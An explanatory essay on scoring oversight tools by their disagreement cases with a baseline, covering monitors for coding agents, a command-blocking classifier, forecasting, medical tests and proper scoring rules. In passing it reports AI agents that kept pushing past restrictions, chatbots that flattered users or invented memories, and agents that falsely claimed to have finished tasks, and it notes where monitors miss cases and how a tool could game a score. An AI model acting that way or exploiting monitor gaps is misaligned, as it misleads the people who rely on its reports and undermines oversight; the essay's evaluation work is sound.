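# Scoring oversight tools on disagreement cases rather than average accuracy

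## Oversight tools and the scores they are usually given

An oversight tool is software whose verdicts help people decide what to check, trust or stop. Monitors read a record of what another system did and flag the suspicious parts. Classifiers sort single items into categories, such as commands to allow and commands to block. Forecasters estimate the probability of a future event. An organisation that adopts such a tool usually has a check in place already, perhaps a human reviewer, a simple rule or a market price. The tool's baseline is this existing method or a cheaper one, and the tool will either work beside it or replace it.

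Evaluators usually score an oversight tool by its average performance over all the cases they have. This is reasonable, but it can make a useful tool look redundant. The tool and the baseline often agree on most cases, so the few where the tool makes a difference have little effect on the average.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI runs over the AI agents its staff use for coding. These agents are language models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands and editing files. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's written reasoning. It assigns a category and a severity, and suspicious sessions go to human reviewers. The baseline is the staff, who sometimes notice an agent misbehaving and report it.

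Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default on several subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users previously approved or refused commands themselves at a permission prompt, and the user at that prompt is the baseline for the classifier.

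Cassi AI's forecasting system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It competes on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters. Natural baselines are superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding forecasting record, and the market price for questions that come from prediction markets. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system now ranks above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. The institute interprets the results as parity rather than superiority, partly because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

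### Scores for yes-or-no verdicts

Evaluators score any of these tools by comparing its verdicts with a reference standard, a set of labels they take as correct. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, works through an invented year of daily rain forecasts. Rain fell on 105 days, and the forecasts predicted it on 82 of them and missed it on 23. On the 260 dry days, the forecasts gave 38 false alarms and correctly predicted no rain 222 times. If rainy days stand in for "bad" cases and dry days for "harmless" ones, the basic scores are as follows.

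- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct: (82 + 222) / 365 = 0.83.
- Recall, also called sensitivity or hit rate, is the share of truly bad cases that the tool flags: 82 / 105 = 0.78.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the tool leaves unflagged: 222 / 260 = 0.85.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, here 0.82. Chance gives 0.5.

Accuracy is misleading when bad cases are rare. If 10 cases in 1,000 are bad, a tool that flags nothing has 99% accuracy and zero recall. A tool that catches 8 of the 10 but raises 50 false alarms has only 94.8% accuracy, so it ranks below the tool that flags nothing. Balanced accuracy reverses the order, with 0.5 for the first tool and about 0.87 for the second.

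Something very similar happened in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. His accuracy over 2,803 forecasts was 96.6%, according to the counts in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*. A critic pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. But Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms, while the constant forecast would have missed all 51. Whether 28 correct warnings justify 72 false alarms depends on how much harm a missed tornado and a needless alarm each do, and neither accuracy nor balanced accuracy weighs errors by the harm to the people affected.

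### Scores for probabilities

Many tools produce a score rather than a verdict, and the user picks the threshold above which to act. AUROC (the area under a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold) is the probability that the tool scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. If two bad cases get 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones get 0.6 and 0.1, the bad case has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though the scores would then mean something quite different if read as probabilities.

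The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they really believe, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, argue that proper scoring rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 gives 0.30, which is worse. If the score used the absolute gap between forecast and outcome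 instead of the squared gap, the forecaster would do better by exaggerating, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

Rare events cause trouble for the Brier score too. If an event happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who says 0.01 every day gets a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent but requires no insight. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the tool with a baseline. It equals one minus the ratio of the tool's error to the baseline's error. A tool with a Brier score of 0.15 against a baseline's 0.20 has a skill score of 0.25, and the forecaster who always says 0.01 has a skill score of zero against the long-run frequency. However, JWGFVR notes that the Brier skill score, unlike the Brier score, is not strictly proper, and that it is unstable in small samples, more so the rarer the event.

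Skill scores at least include a comparison with a baseline, but in meteorology the baseline is usually something unskilled, such as the long-term average or yesterday's weather. Someone deciding whether to install an oversight tool needs to compare it with the check already in use.

### Quality alone and value added

How good a tool is by itself is a separate question from what it adds to the check already in place, and medical researchers have long studied the difference. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, give the example of a test that detects 70% of patients with a disease. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how serious the disease is and partly on whether existing tests also detect 70%. Researchers often leave out the comparison with existing tests. Of the 88 reviews of diagnostic accuracy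 in the Cochrane Library in November 2017, 52 set out to compare tests, yet more than two thirds of the studies they drew on had examined only one of the tests in question.

Comparing the recall of two tests does not show how much one adds to the other. Suppose an old test and a new one each detect 70 of 100 patients, and doctors act if either is positive. The new test adds nothing if both detect the same 70 people, but the two together detect about 91 if their misses are unrelated. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, guidance for studies of diagnostic tests, therefore advises researchers whose tests correlate strongly to report the correlation and consider dropping one of the tests.

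What counts as adding something also depends on the new test's role. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, distinguish tests that replace an existing one, triage tests that determine who goes on to it, and add-on tests that follow it. A triage test may be useful even if it is less accurate than the existing test, because it spares people an expensive or invasive procedure. When an add-on test is meant to find patients whom earlier tests missed, Bossuyt and colleagues point out that the whole change in accuracy comes from people who tested negative before and positive on the new test, so researchers can restrict the study to them.

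For an oversight tool, a disagreement case is one where the tool and the baseline give different verdicts, and the disagreement rate is the share of all cases where this happens. When the verdicts are probabilities, the evaluator first states how far apart they must be to count as a disagreement. With a margin of 0.10, a forecaster at 0.70 and a market price at 0.55 disagree, while 0.60 and 0.55 do not. A shared error is a case where the tool and the baseline agree and are both wrong.

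Anthropic published an experiment that shows all of these. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous. The testers refused 143 of the commands, and the classifier blocked 937. The rest of the table can be calculated from the published head-to-head counts.

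| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier alone has a recall of 89%. Adding it to human approval raises the number of commands stopped from 143 to 943. If the classifier is already running, keeping the human prompt stops only 6 more commands. The 806 commands in the two cells where the verdicts differ are the disagreement cases, and the 110 that got past both are shared errors. A major limitation is that the experiment cannot measure specificity, because every swapped command was dangerous. A classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053. The testers were also not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than someone with files to lose.

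### OpenAI's monitor and GovAI's reply

OpenAI's account of its monitor mixes the two questions. Tarre reports that over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every session that employees had reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases of misbehavior".

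GovAI's point holds in a hypothetical case where employees notice the 20 crudest of 200 bad sessions. One monitor flags only those 20, and another flags the same 20 and 150 more. Both match the employees perfectly because they catch everything the employees noticed, but the first has a recall of 10% and adds nothing to what staff already report. A perfect match reflects only the cases employees had already found, where a new tool has least to contribute.

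Beyond the match, OpenAI says in the passage Tarre quotes that the monitor "has surfaced additional cases that likely would have gone unnoticed". This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns added value, but Tarre's account gives no count of those cases. OpenAI also concedes that it cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses on real traffic, so the number of shared errors is unknown.

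GovAI recommends that companies report how much of their agents' output they monitor, what fraction of synthetic attacks (transcripts that evaluators write to contain harmful actions) reaches human review, what fraction of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It adds that these figures are of little use unless the attacks resemble real ones.

### The claim, and the case for averages

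Ensuring that test cases resemble real ones is hardest after a regime change, when the process that produces the cases shifts and patterns that used to hold fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one. Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. A new model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying, and OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the resulting unwanted behaviour. OpenAI noticed it during limited internal use, paused access, wrote new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that evaluates a whole run instead of one action at a time. An oversight tool could have had an excellent average score on the earlier models' sessions, which would have included few cases of the new kind.

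The claim is that evaluators should judge an oversight tool chiefly by its disagreement cases, especially when conditions may change. Meteorologists have a related worry about averages. JWGFVR warns that pooling all samples can bias the result toward the most commonly sampled conditions, such as days with no severe weather. It suggests splitting the cases into strata, which are groups defined by a stated rule and scored separately.

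There is still a strong case for averages. An average uses all the data, so chance affects it less than it affects a score on a small subset, and JWGFVR cautions that every stratum needs enough samples to be trustworthy. An average also weights each kind of case by how often it occurs, which matters to the person who has to answer the false alarms. It is also hard to game if the score is strictly proper and the evaluator fixes the list of cases in advance. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because if any forecast above 0.5 counts as a "yes", a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 can report 1 and expect the same accuracy. A Brier score over a list fixed in advance meets both conditions, but an evaluator who is free to choose the subset has one more way to favour a particular tool.

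## How disagreement cases decide the difference between two tools

If two tools give yes-or-no verdicts on the same cases, the difference between their accuracies comes entirely from the disagreement cases. On all other cases, the tools are both right or both wrong, so those cases affect the two accuracies equally.

### The accuracy identity

Suppose an evaluator runs a new tool and its baseline on N cases. The new tool is right and the baseline wrong on b of them, and the baseline is right and the new tool wrong on c of them. Each tool also gets credit for the cases that both got right, but this cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one accuracy from the other:

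accuracy difference = (b − c) / N

Opposite answers to a yes-or-no question cannot both be right or both be wrong, so there are b + c disagreement cases and the disagreement rate d is (b + c) / N. Let w be the share of disagreement cases that the new tool gets right, b / (b + c). Then b = wdN and c = (1 − w)dN, and the difference becomes:

accuracy difference = d(2w − 1)

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to check whether making a language model cheaper to run has made it less accurate.

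Suppose the two tools disagree on 200 of 10,000 cases and the new tool is right on 120 of the 200. The disagreement rate, d, is then 0.02 and the fraction of those cases the new tool gets right, w, is 0.6, so the gain in accuracy is 0.02 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. If the old tool's accuracy is 95.0%, the new tool's is 95.4%. The difference is much larger on the cases where the choice of tool matters, where the new tool is right 60% of the time and the old one 40%.

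The gap can never exceed d. If the new tool were right on all 200 disagreement cases, it would gain only 2 points. The gap may therefore be small because the new tool rarely disagrees with the baseline, or because it disagrees often but is right in only about half of those cases.

The second explanation is common among compressed language models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between such models and their originals. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a 198-question test, the compressed model lost 34 of the original's correct answers and gained 34 others.

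In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes "flips" and treated them as a sign that compression changes a model's behaviour. But Kübler and colleagues found that running the same model again flipped 1.3% of its results because of rounding errors in the computation. If a monitor is built on a language model, some of its disagreements with the baseline will be such noise. Running the monitor twice on the same cases gives a rough idea of how many.

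### McNemar's test

A split of 120 to 80 could also be luck. The usual check is McNemar's test, published in 1947, which assumes that each tool is equally likely to be right on a disagreement case. The expected split is then 100 to 100. If b and c are the two observed counts, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), here (120 − 80)² / 200 = 8. If the assumption were true, a value at least this large would occur about once in 200 trials (p ≈ 0.005).

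The same gain in accuracy can rest on much stronger or much weaker evidence. All three tools below gain 0.4 points over 10,000 cases:

| Disagreement cases | New tool right | Baseline right | Statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | below 0.0001 |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 8 | 0.005 |
| 2,000 | 1,020 | 980 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

Evaluators who ignore the pairing lose information. If they treated 95.0% and 95.4% as results from two separate sets of 10,000 cases, they would get a p-value of about 0.19 and might conclude that the tools don't differ. Kübler and colleagues also show that cases where the tools agree add work without helping to identify the better tool. They cut a benchmark of 12,032 questions almost in half by removing those unlikely to produce a disagreement, and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements between one compressed model and its original.

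The formula is an approximation, so with few disagreements it is better to calculate the probability directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, where only one method is right on 8 and only the other is right on 1. The exact test treats these nine disagreements as fair coin tosses, which would split at least this unevenly with a probability of 20/512, or 3.9%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too conservative and recommend a "mid-p" version, which gives half weight to the probability of the observed split and lowers the figure to 2.1%.

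A high p-value does not show that two tools are equivalent. In Singh's extreme case, the p-value was 1.0 although a third of the results had changed. Even to claim equal accuracy, the evaluator must state a margin in advance and then use enough cases. The number needed is proportional to the disagreement rate, d, and to the inverse square of the margin. Singh calculates that at a disagreement rate of 12%, the median in his collection, establishing that two accuracies are within 2 points of each other takes 1,855 cases, and a 1-point margin takes 7,420. These figures are minimums because they assume that the true difference is zero.

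### A weaker instrument that still finds missed cases

McNemar's test helps someone choose between two tools, but someone who could run both has a different question. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) reports data relevant to that question. The study compared two tools for detecting bad behaviour in 720 chatbot replies. Half came from chatbots instructed to flatter the user, foster dependence or invent memories, and half from chatbots instructed to be honest. One tool was a small "auditor" model with 146 million parameters, and the other was a "judge", a leading language model that gave a yes-or-no verdict. The reference standard was a label for whether the bad behaviour had actually appeared in the reply.

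Both instruments were right on 484 replies, the auditor alone on 39, the judge alone on 170, and neither on 27. The auditor was 73% accurate and the judge 91%. They disagreed on 29% of replies, and the auditor was right on only 19% of those. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰, so replacing the judge with the auditor would clearly reduce accuracy.

Shin's published rates also make it possible to work out which instrument flagged what:

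| | Behaviour appeared: judge flagged | Behaviour appeared: judge passed | No bad behaviour: judge flagged | No bad behaviour: judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flagged | 114 | 37 | 0 | 123 |
| Auditor passed | 47 | 27 | 2 | 370 |

The judge missed 64 of the 225 replies with bad behaviour, and the auditor caught 37 of those. Flagging a reply when either instrument does raises recall from the judge's 72% to 88%, but it also raises the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 25%. Flagging only when both do lowers recall to 51% but produces no false alarms among the 495 harmless replies. Both rules are less accurate than the judge alone, at 79% for "either" and 85% for "both" against 91%. The "either" rule could still be useful as a wide first screen, and the "both" rule as a very reliable confirmation.

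These results are provisional, as Shin acknowledges, because a single leading language model assigned the labels. The judge's lead may partly reflect agreement between two similar models. Some of the auditor's 123 apparent false alarms could be real cases that both larger models missed, and some of its 37 extra catches could be labelling errors. People would need to check the replies to settle this.

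If the labels are right, adding the auditor to the judge catches 37 more real cases but raises 123 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a real case is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Costs and the direction of disagreement

Suppose a tool flags 200 cases that the baseline passed, 100 of those flags are correct, and the two agree on everything else. Then w is 0.5 and accuracy is unchanged. But if a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the tool prevents 10,000 units of harm by catching 100 misses and adds 100 units through false alarms, for a net reduction of 9,900.

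If the tool instead passes 200 cases that the baseline flagged, and 100 of them are again real, then d, w and accuracy are the same as before, but the tool now causes a net loss of 9,900. An evaluator who reports only d and w cannot distinguish the two tools.

With these weights, extra flags are worth having whenever more than 1 in 101 is real. If only 2 of the 200 were real, the tool would get 196 fewer cases right, but its benefit would still outweigh its harm, 200 to 198. This assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, which may not hold if reviewers have a fixed number of hours or start to ignore alerts.

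Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking tools by accuracy means treating the two kinds of error as equally bad. They think this is rarely justified. But they used a language model to survey papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric at two, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability).

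In medicine, the probability of disease at which a doctor acts implies how the doctor weighs unnecessary treatment against missed disease. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ovarian tumours, where doctors choose between conservative surgery and a more extensive operation meant for cancer. Choosing the extensive operation whenever the risk of cancer is at least 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to between 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit, which subtracts false positives, weighted by this ratio, from true positives. Since people disagree about the ratio, it makes sense to calculate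 net benefit over a range of ratios.

A German study of breast cancer screening shows how much the direction of a disagreement can matter. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 260,739 women whose scans were read by at least one radiologist with AI support. If a radiologist passed a scan that the AI system had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. In the other direction, radiologists sent 8,032 scans to a consensus meeting even though the system had tagged them as normal. These led to 1,905 recalls and 20 diagnoses.

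There were about 3 recalls for each cancer after accepted alerts, and about 95 for each cancer when radiologists overrode a "normal" tag. The alerts look like a good addition. Letting the system dismiss scans alone is a harder choice, because it would have spared 1,885 women without a cancer diagnosis from recall but missed 20 cancers. The counts leave out any cancers in the scans from the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, so they do not give the system's true w.

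Almost none of this would show up in an average over all the women. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, with a similar recall rate. One more cancer per 1,000 is a large improvement for a screening programme, but it adds only 0.1 percentage points to accuracy.

### Averages over calm and changing conditions

An average can also hide a difference when the stakes are the same for every case but conditions are not. Consider a baseline and a tool over 1,000 periods, 20 of which follow a regime change:

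| | Baseline's loss per period | Tool's loss per period |
|---|---|---|
| 980 calm periods | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 periods of change | 10 | 5 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 1.180 | 1.178 |

The tool halves the loss in periods of change but raises it by 10% in calm periods. At this mix of the two, the effects nearly cancel, so the averages are almost identical.

The ranking is also sensitive to how many periods of change the data include. With 19 instead of 20, the baseline would have the better average, 1.171 against the tool's 1.174. If a tenth of the periods were periods of change, the tool's average would be much better, at 1.49 against the baseline's 1.90. An evaluator whose data came only from calm periods would find the tool 10% worse and probably reject it.

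If the mix will stay at 2% and only the total loss matters, the averages are correct and the tool is hardly worth installing as a replacement for the baseline. The separate figures matter when the future mix is uncertain, or when one large loss is worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount. They also matter to someone who can run both, because using the baseline in calm periods and the tool during changes would lower the average to 1.080, although this requires recognising a change while it is happening.

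### When the average is the right target

The difference in average accuracy is the right basis for a decision when three conditions hold:

- A miss and a false alarm cost the same.
- The mix of cases in the test matches the mix in use.
- The tool will replace the baseline, so nobody will combine their verdicts.

Under these conditions, the user gains exactly d(2w − 1) per case. Knowing d and w separately helps in judging whether the gain is due to luck, but it does not change which tool has the better expected result.

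The first condition can be relaxed if both tools flag the same number of cases. The tool that catches more real cases must then raise fewer false alarms, so it is better however misses and false alarms are weighed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) makes this kind of comparison between tools for finding sessions in which an AI agent said it had completed a task but the system's records showed it had not. At the same flag rate, simple classifiers based on word or command frequencies caught four to eight times as many of these sessions as the best language-model judge. The classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled sessions from the same benchmarks, but this is still the relevant figure for a team that can review a fixed number of sessions and will run only one detector.

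Sometimes there is no baseline to compare a new tool against. *Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for designing studies of medical tests, includes the case of screening for a disease that nobody currently screens for. The evaluator can then measure only the test's own performance. Cases where two tools agree also matter when judging whether a tool is good enough in absolute terms. Two tools that disagree on 2% of cases could both be right on most of the other 98%, or both wrong on half of them.

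### What to report otherwise

If any of the conditions fails, the evaluator should report d, w, the direction of each disagreement and the assumed costs. For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest way to give the first three is a table like the one for Shin's auditor and judge, which cross-tabulates the two instruments separately for real and harmless cases. (With probabilities, the size of each disagreement matters too.)

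Medical researchers have long known this format but seldom use it. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Vali, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined 100 studies that compared tests. In 90 of them, the same patients took more than one test, but only 9 of those 90 reported the joint table.

The table matters even for the earlier example with 200 disagreements in 10,000 cases. Suppose the new tool alone flagged 150 cases, of which 110 were real, and the baseline alone flagged 50, of which 40 were real. The new tool is still right on 120 disagreement cases: the 110 real cases it flagged and the 10 false alarms it avoided. Replacing the baseline would catch 70 more real cases and add 30 false alarms. Running both tools and flagging a case when either does would catch 110 more real cases than the baseline alone and add 40 false alarms. If a miss is weighted 100 and a false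 alarm 1, replacing the baseline is worth 6,970 and running both is worth 10,960, before subtracting the cost of running the second tool.

Evaluators can also release both tools' verdicts on every case, as Singh recommends, so that users can decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters and how to group the cases. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none included case-by-case results for the tasks it covered.

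## Selecting cases by outcome, and scores that avoid the problem

An average can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare disasters, but scoring only the occasions when disaster struck rewards forecasters who always predict disaster.

Suppose a river has a 10% chance of flooding on any given day. An honest forecaster says 0.1 every day and an alarmist says 0.9. Their mean Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

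| | Flood days only | All days |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster (0.1) | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Alarmist (0.9) | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The alarmist looks almost perfect on flood days. But the comparison leaves out the other nine days in ten, when the alarmist scores 0.81 and the honest forecaster scores 0.01.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They write that if evaluators look only at catastrophes that happened, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". They argue that the public routinely judges forecasts this way, and one of their examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. An appeals court acquitted the scientists, and Italy's supreme court upheld the acquittals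 in 2015.

Giving disasters extra weight, instead of dropping the other days, causes a milder form of the same problem. If flood days count w times as much as other days and the true probability is p, the report with the best expected Brier score is:

best report = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and w = 9, the best report is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as w grows. The Brier score is strictly proper, but multiplying it by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

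Recall is also computed only on bad cases, so a tool that flags everything has perfect recall. This is not a problem if the evaluator reports specificity alongside it, but that was impossible in Anthropic's experiment with swapped commands.

### A simulation and a real example

The alarmist above is a caricature, but the problem also affects forecasters with real information. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the noise accounts for two thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. The "unconditional" forecaster always reports the long-run average, which is zero. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but always adds 2.5. Their mean squared errors over 10,000 draws were:

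| | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is about ten times worse overall but scores best on extreme outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part is on average only a third of that, 0.67, and the rest is luck that nobody could have predicted. The perfect forecaster is therefore about 1.33 too low, while the extremist, at 3.17, is only about 1.17 too high.

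The ranking does not always reverse. When the noise was small, the perfect forecaster also scored best on extreme outcomes, because they were then mostly predictable. The distortion is greatest where outcomes are hardest to predict, and Lerch and colleagues mention economics and earthquakes as likely examples.

They also tested four statistical models on US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. One model had fixed coefficients and constant volatility, and another let both drift over time. The table gives the models' errors for the current quarter, measured by the CRPS, a score for probability forecasts explained below (lower is better). The extreme quarters are those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, about a tenth of the data each.

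| | Simple model | Drifting model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, all quarters | 0.330 | 0.292 |
| Growth, extreme quarters | 0.654 | 0.659 |
| Inflation, all quarters | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Inflation, extreme quarters | 0.214 | 0.236 |

The drifting model is better over all quarters but worse on the extreme ones. The same reversal occurs for forecasts four quarters ahead. About eleven extreme quarters per series are too few to support firm conclusions, and the gap for current-quarter growth is tiny. But scores restricted to the extreme quarters also make all four models appear to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is absurd.

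### Which subsets are safe

Evaluators can still score a subset of cases if they select it using only information the forecaster could have had when making the forecast. Suppose they keep only the days when the river was already above three metres in the morning, and it floods on 40% of those days. An honest forecaster who says 0.4 expects a Brier score of 0.24, and an alarmist who says 0.9 expects 0.49. The honest forecaster still expects the better (lower) score, because the selection uses no information that the forecaster lacked. Keeping only the flood days would select cases by the outcome itself, which the forecaster could not have known.

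Lerch and colleagues state that grouping cases by the forecast value causes no problem, but that evaluators should avoid grouping them by the realised outcome. The same reasoning permits grouping by any condition that was observable in advance. An evaluator of a monitor for coding agents could therefore score the sessions in which the agent ran into a permission block, since the block is visible to the monitor. Choosing sessions that investigators later confirmed as harmful would be selecting by outcome. So would choosing recession quarters, because economists date recessions in retrospect.

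Selecting cases where a tool disagrees with its baseline does not select by outcome, since both forecasts exist before the outcome. However, a tool can influence which cases count by changing its own forecasts. If the evaluator averages the Brier score only over cases where the tool differs from the baseline by more than 0.10, the tool can copy the baseline whenever it is unsure and be scored only on its easiest cases. The disagreement rate would reveal this, so the evaluator should report it with the score.

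### Successful extreme predictions as a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting a crash or a surprise hit may indicate poor judgment, even though people often treat forecasters who do so as experts. They derive this from a formal model and report consistent results from two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of professional economic forecasters. According to Lerch and colleagues, forecasters in the survey who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse over all outcomes.

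A forecaster who weighs evidence sensibly seldom has enough of it to justify an extreme prediction. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of the research, explains that forecasters who overreact to signals make extreme predictions more often, and some of those predictions turn out to be right. If crashes come once in twenty years, an economist who predicts one every year will catch every crash but be wrong in the other nineteen years.

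A correct extreme prediction can still reflect good judgment. If the warning signs were strong, a good forecaster would have made it too. We can tell by looking at the forecaster's whole record, including the extreme predictions that failed.

### Scores for the whole distribution

Evaluators who care most about extremes can instead use a score that emphasises them but still counts every case. The usual choice is a version of the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It applies when a forecaster gives a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. If F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then:

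CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. For any single z, the squared term is the Brier score for predicting whether the outcome will be at most z. The CRPS adds up these scores over all z.

The threshold-weighted CRPS gives some of these questions more weight than others:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w(z) depends on the level z in the question, not on the outcome. To focus on values above a threshold t, the evaluator sets w(z) to 1 above t and 0 below it.

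Suppose a day's temperature has a 10% chance of being 42 °C and is otherwise 32 °C, and t is 40 °C. The honest forecaster gives a 10% chance of exceeding each level from 40 to 42 °C, so its score is two degrees times the Brier score from the flood example. That averages 0.18 over all days, against 1.46 for an alarmist who gives a 90% chance of 42 °C. The alarmist does worse on average because of the cool days, when the score penalizes it for the probability it placed above 40 °C.

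The true distribution minimises the expected twCRPS, but with this all-or-nothing weight, so does any forecast that matches it above t. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster had the best twCRPS, at 0.018, and the extremist had the worst, at 0.575. Under the twCRPS, the drifting model also regained its lead in the US data, scoring 0.052 against 0.062 for current-quarter growth and 0.018 against 0.026 for inflation.

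An alternative, the outcome-weighted CRPS, is also proper. It scores only the cases above the threshold, but first adjusts each forecast as if the forecaster had known that the threshold would be crossed. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, by Allen, Bhend and colleagues, points out that this score measures only how well the forecast predicts the severity of an event. Someone who gave a heatwave a 1% chance and someone who gave it a 90% chance get the same score if their distributions above the threshold have the same shape. To also score how well forecasts predict whether the event happens, evaluators can add a Brier score or use the twCRPS, which covers both aspects.

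Weighted scores also have a weakness when extremes are very rare. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the twCRPS depends only on how much probability each forecaster placed above it, and the forecaster who placed the least there gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution in which extremes were fairly common. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the twCRPS increasingly favoured a forecast that made extremes too unlikely over one that was closer to the truth. Setting the threshold too high for the data therefore creates the opposite bias to scoring only disasters, which favours forecasters who overstate the risk.

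The weighted scores also did not consistently make it easier to detect the better forecaster. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test compares how much probability the forecasts gave to every outcome, including ordinary ones. This also favours averaging over all cases. An evaluator can use a weighted score to locate a difference between forecasters, but an ordinary proper score may be better for establishing that a difference exists.

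### Scores for a single number

Many forecasts are a single number, such as a predicted temperature, and evaluators usually score them by squared error. There are again two ways to focus on values above a threshold t. If x is the forecast and y the outcome, they are:

- Outcome-weighted squared error: the mean of (x − y)² over the cases where y > t.
- Threshold-weighted squared error: the mean over all cases of (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊, where (a)₊ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise.

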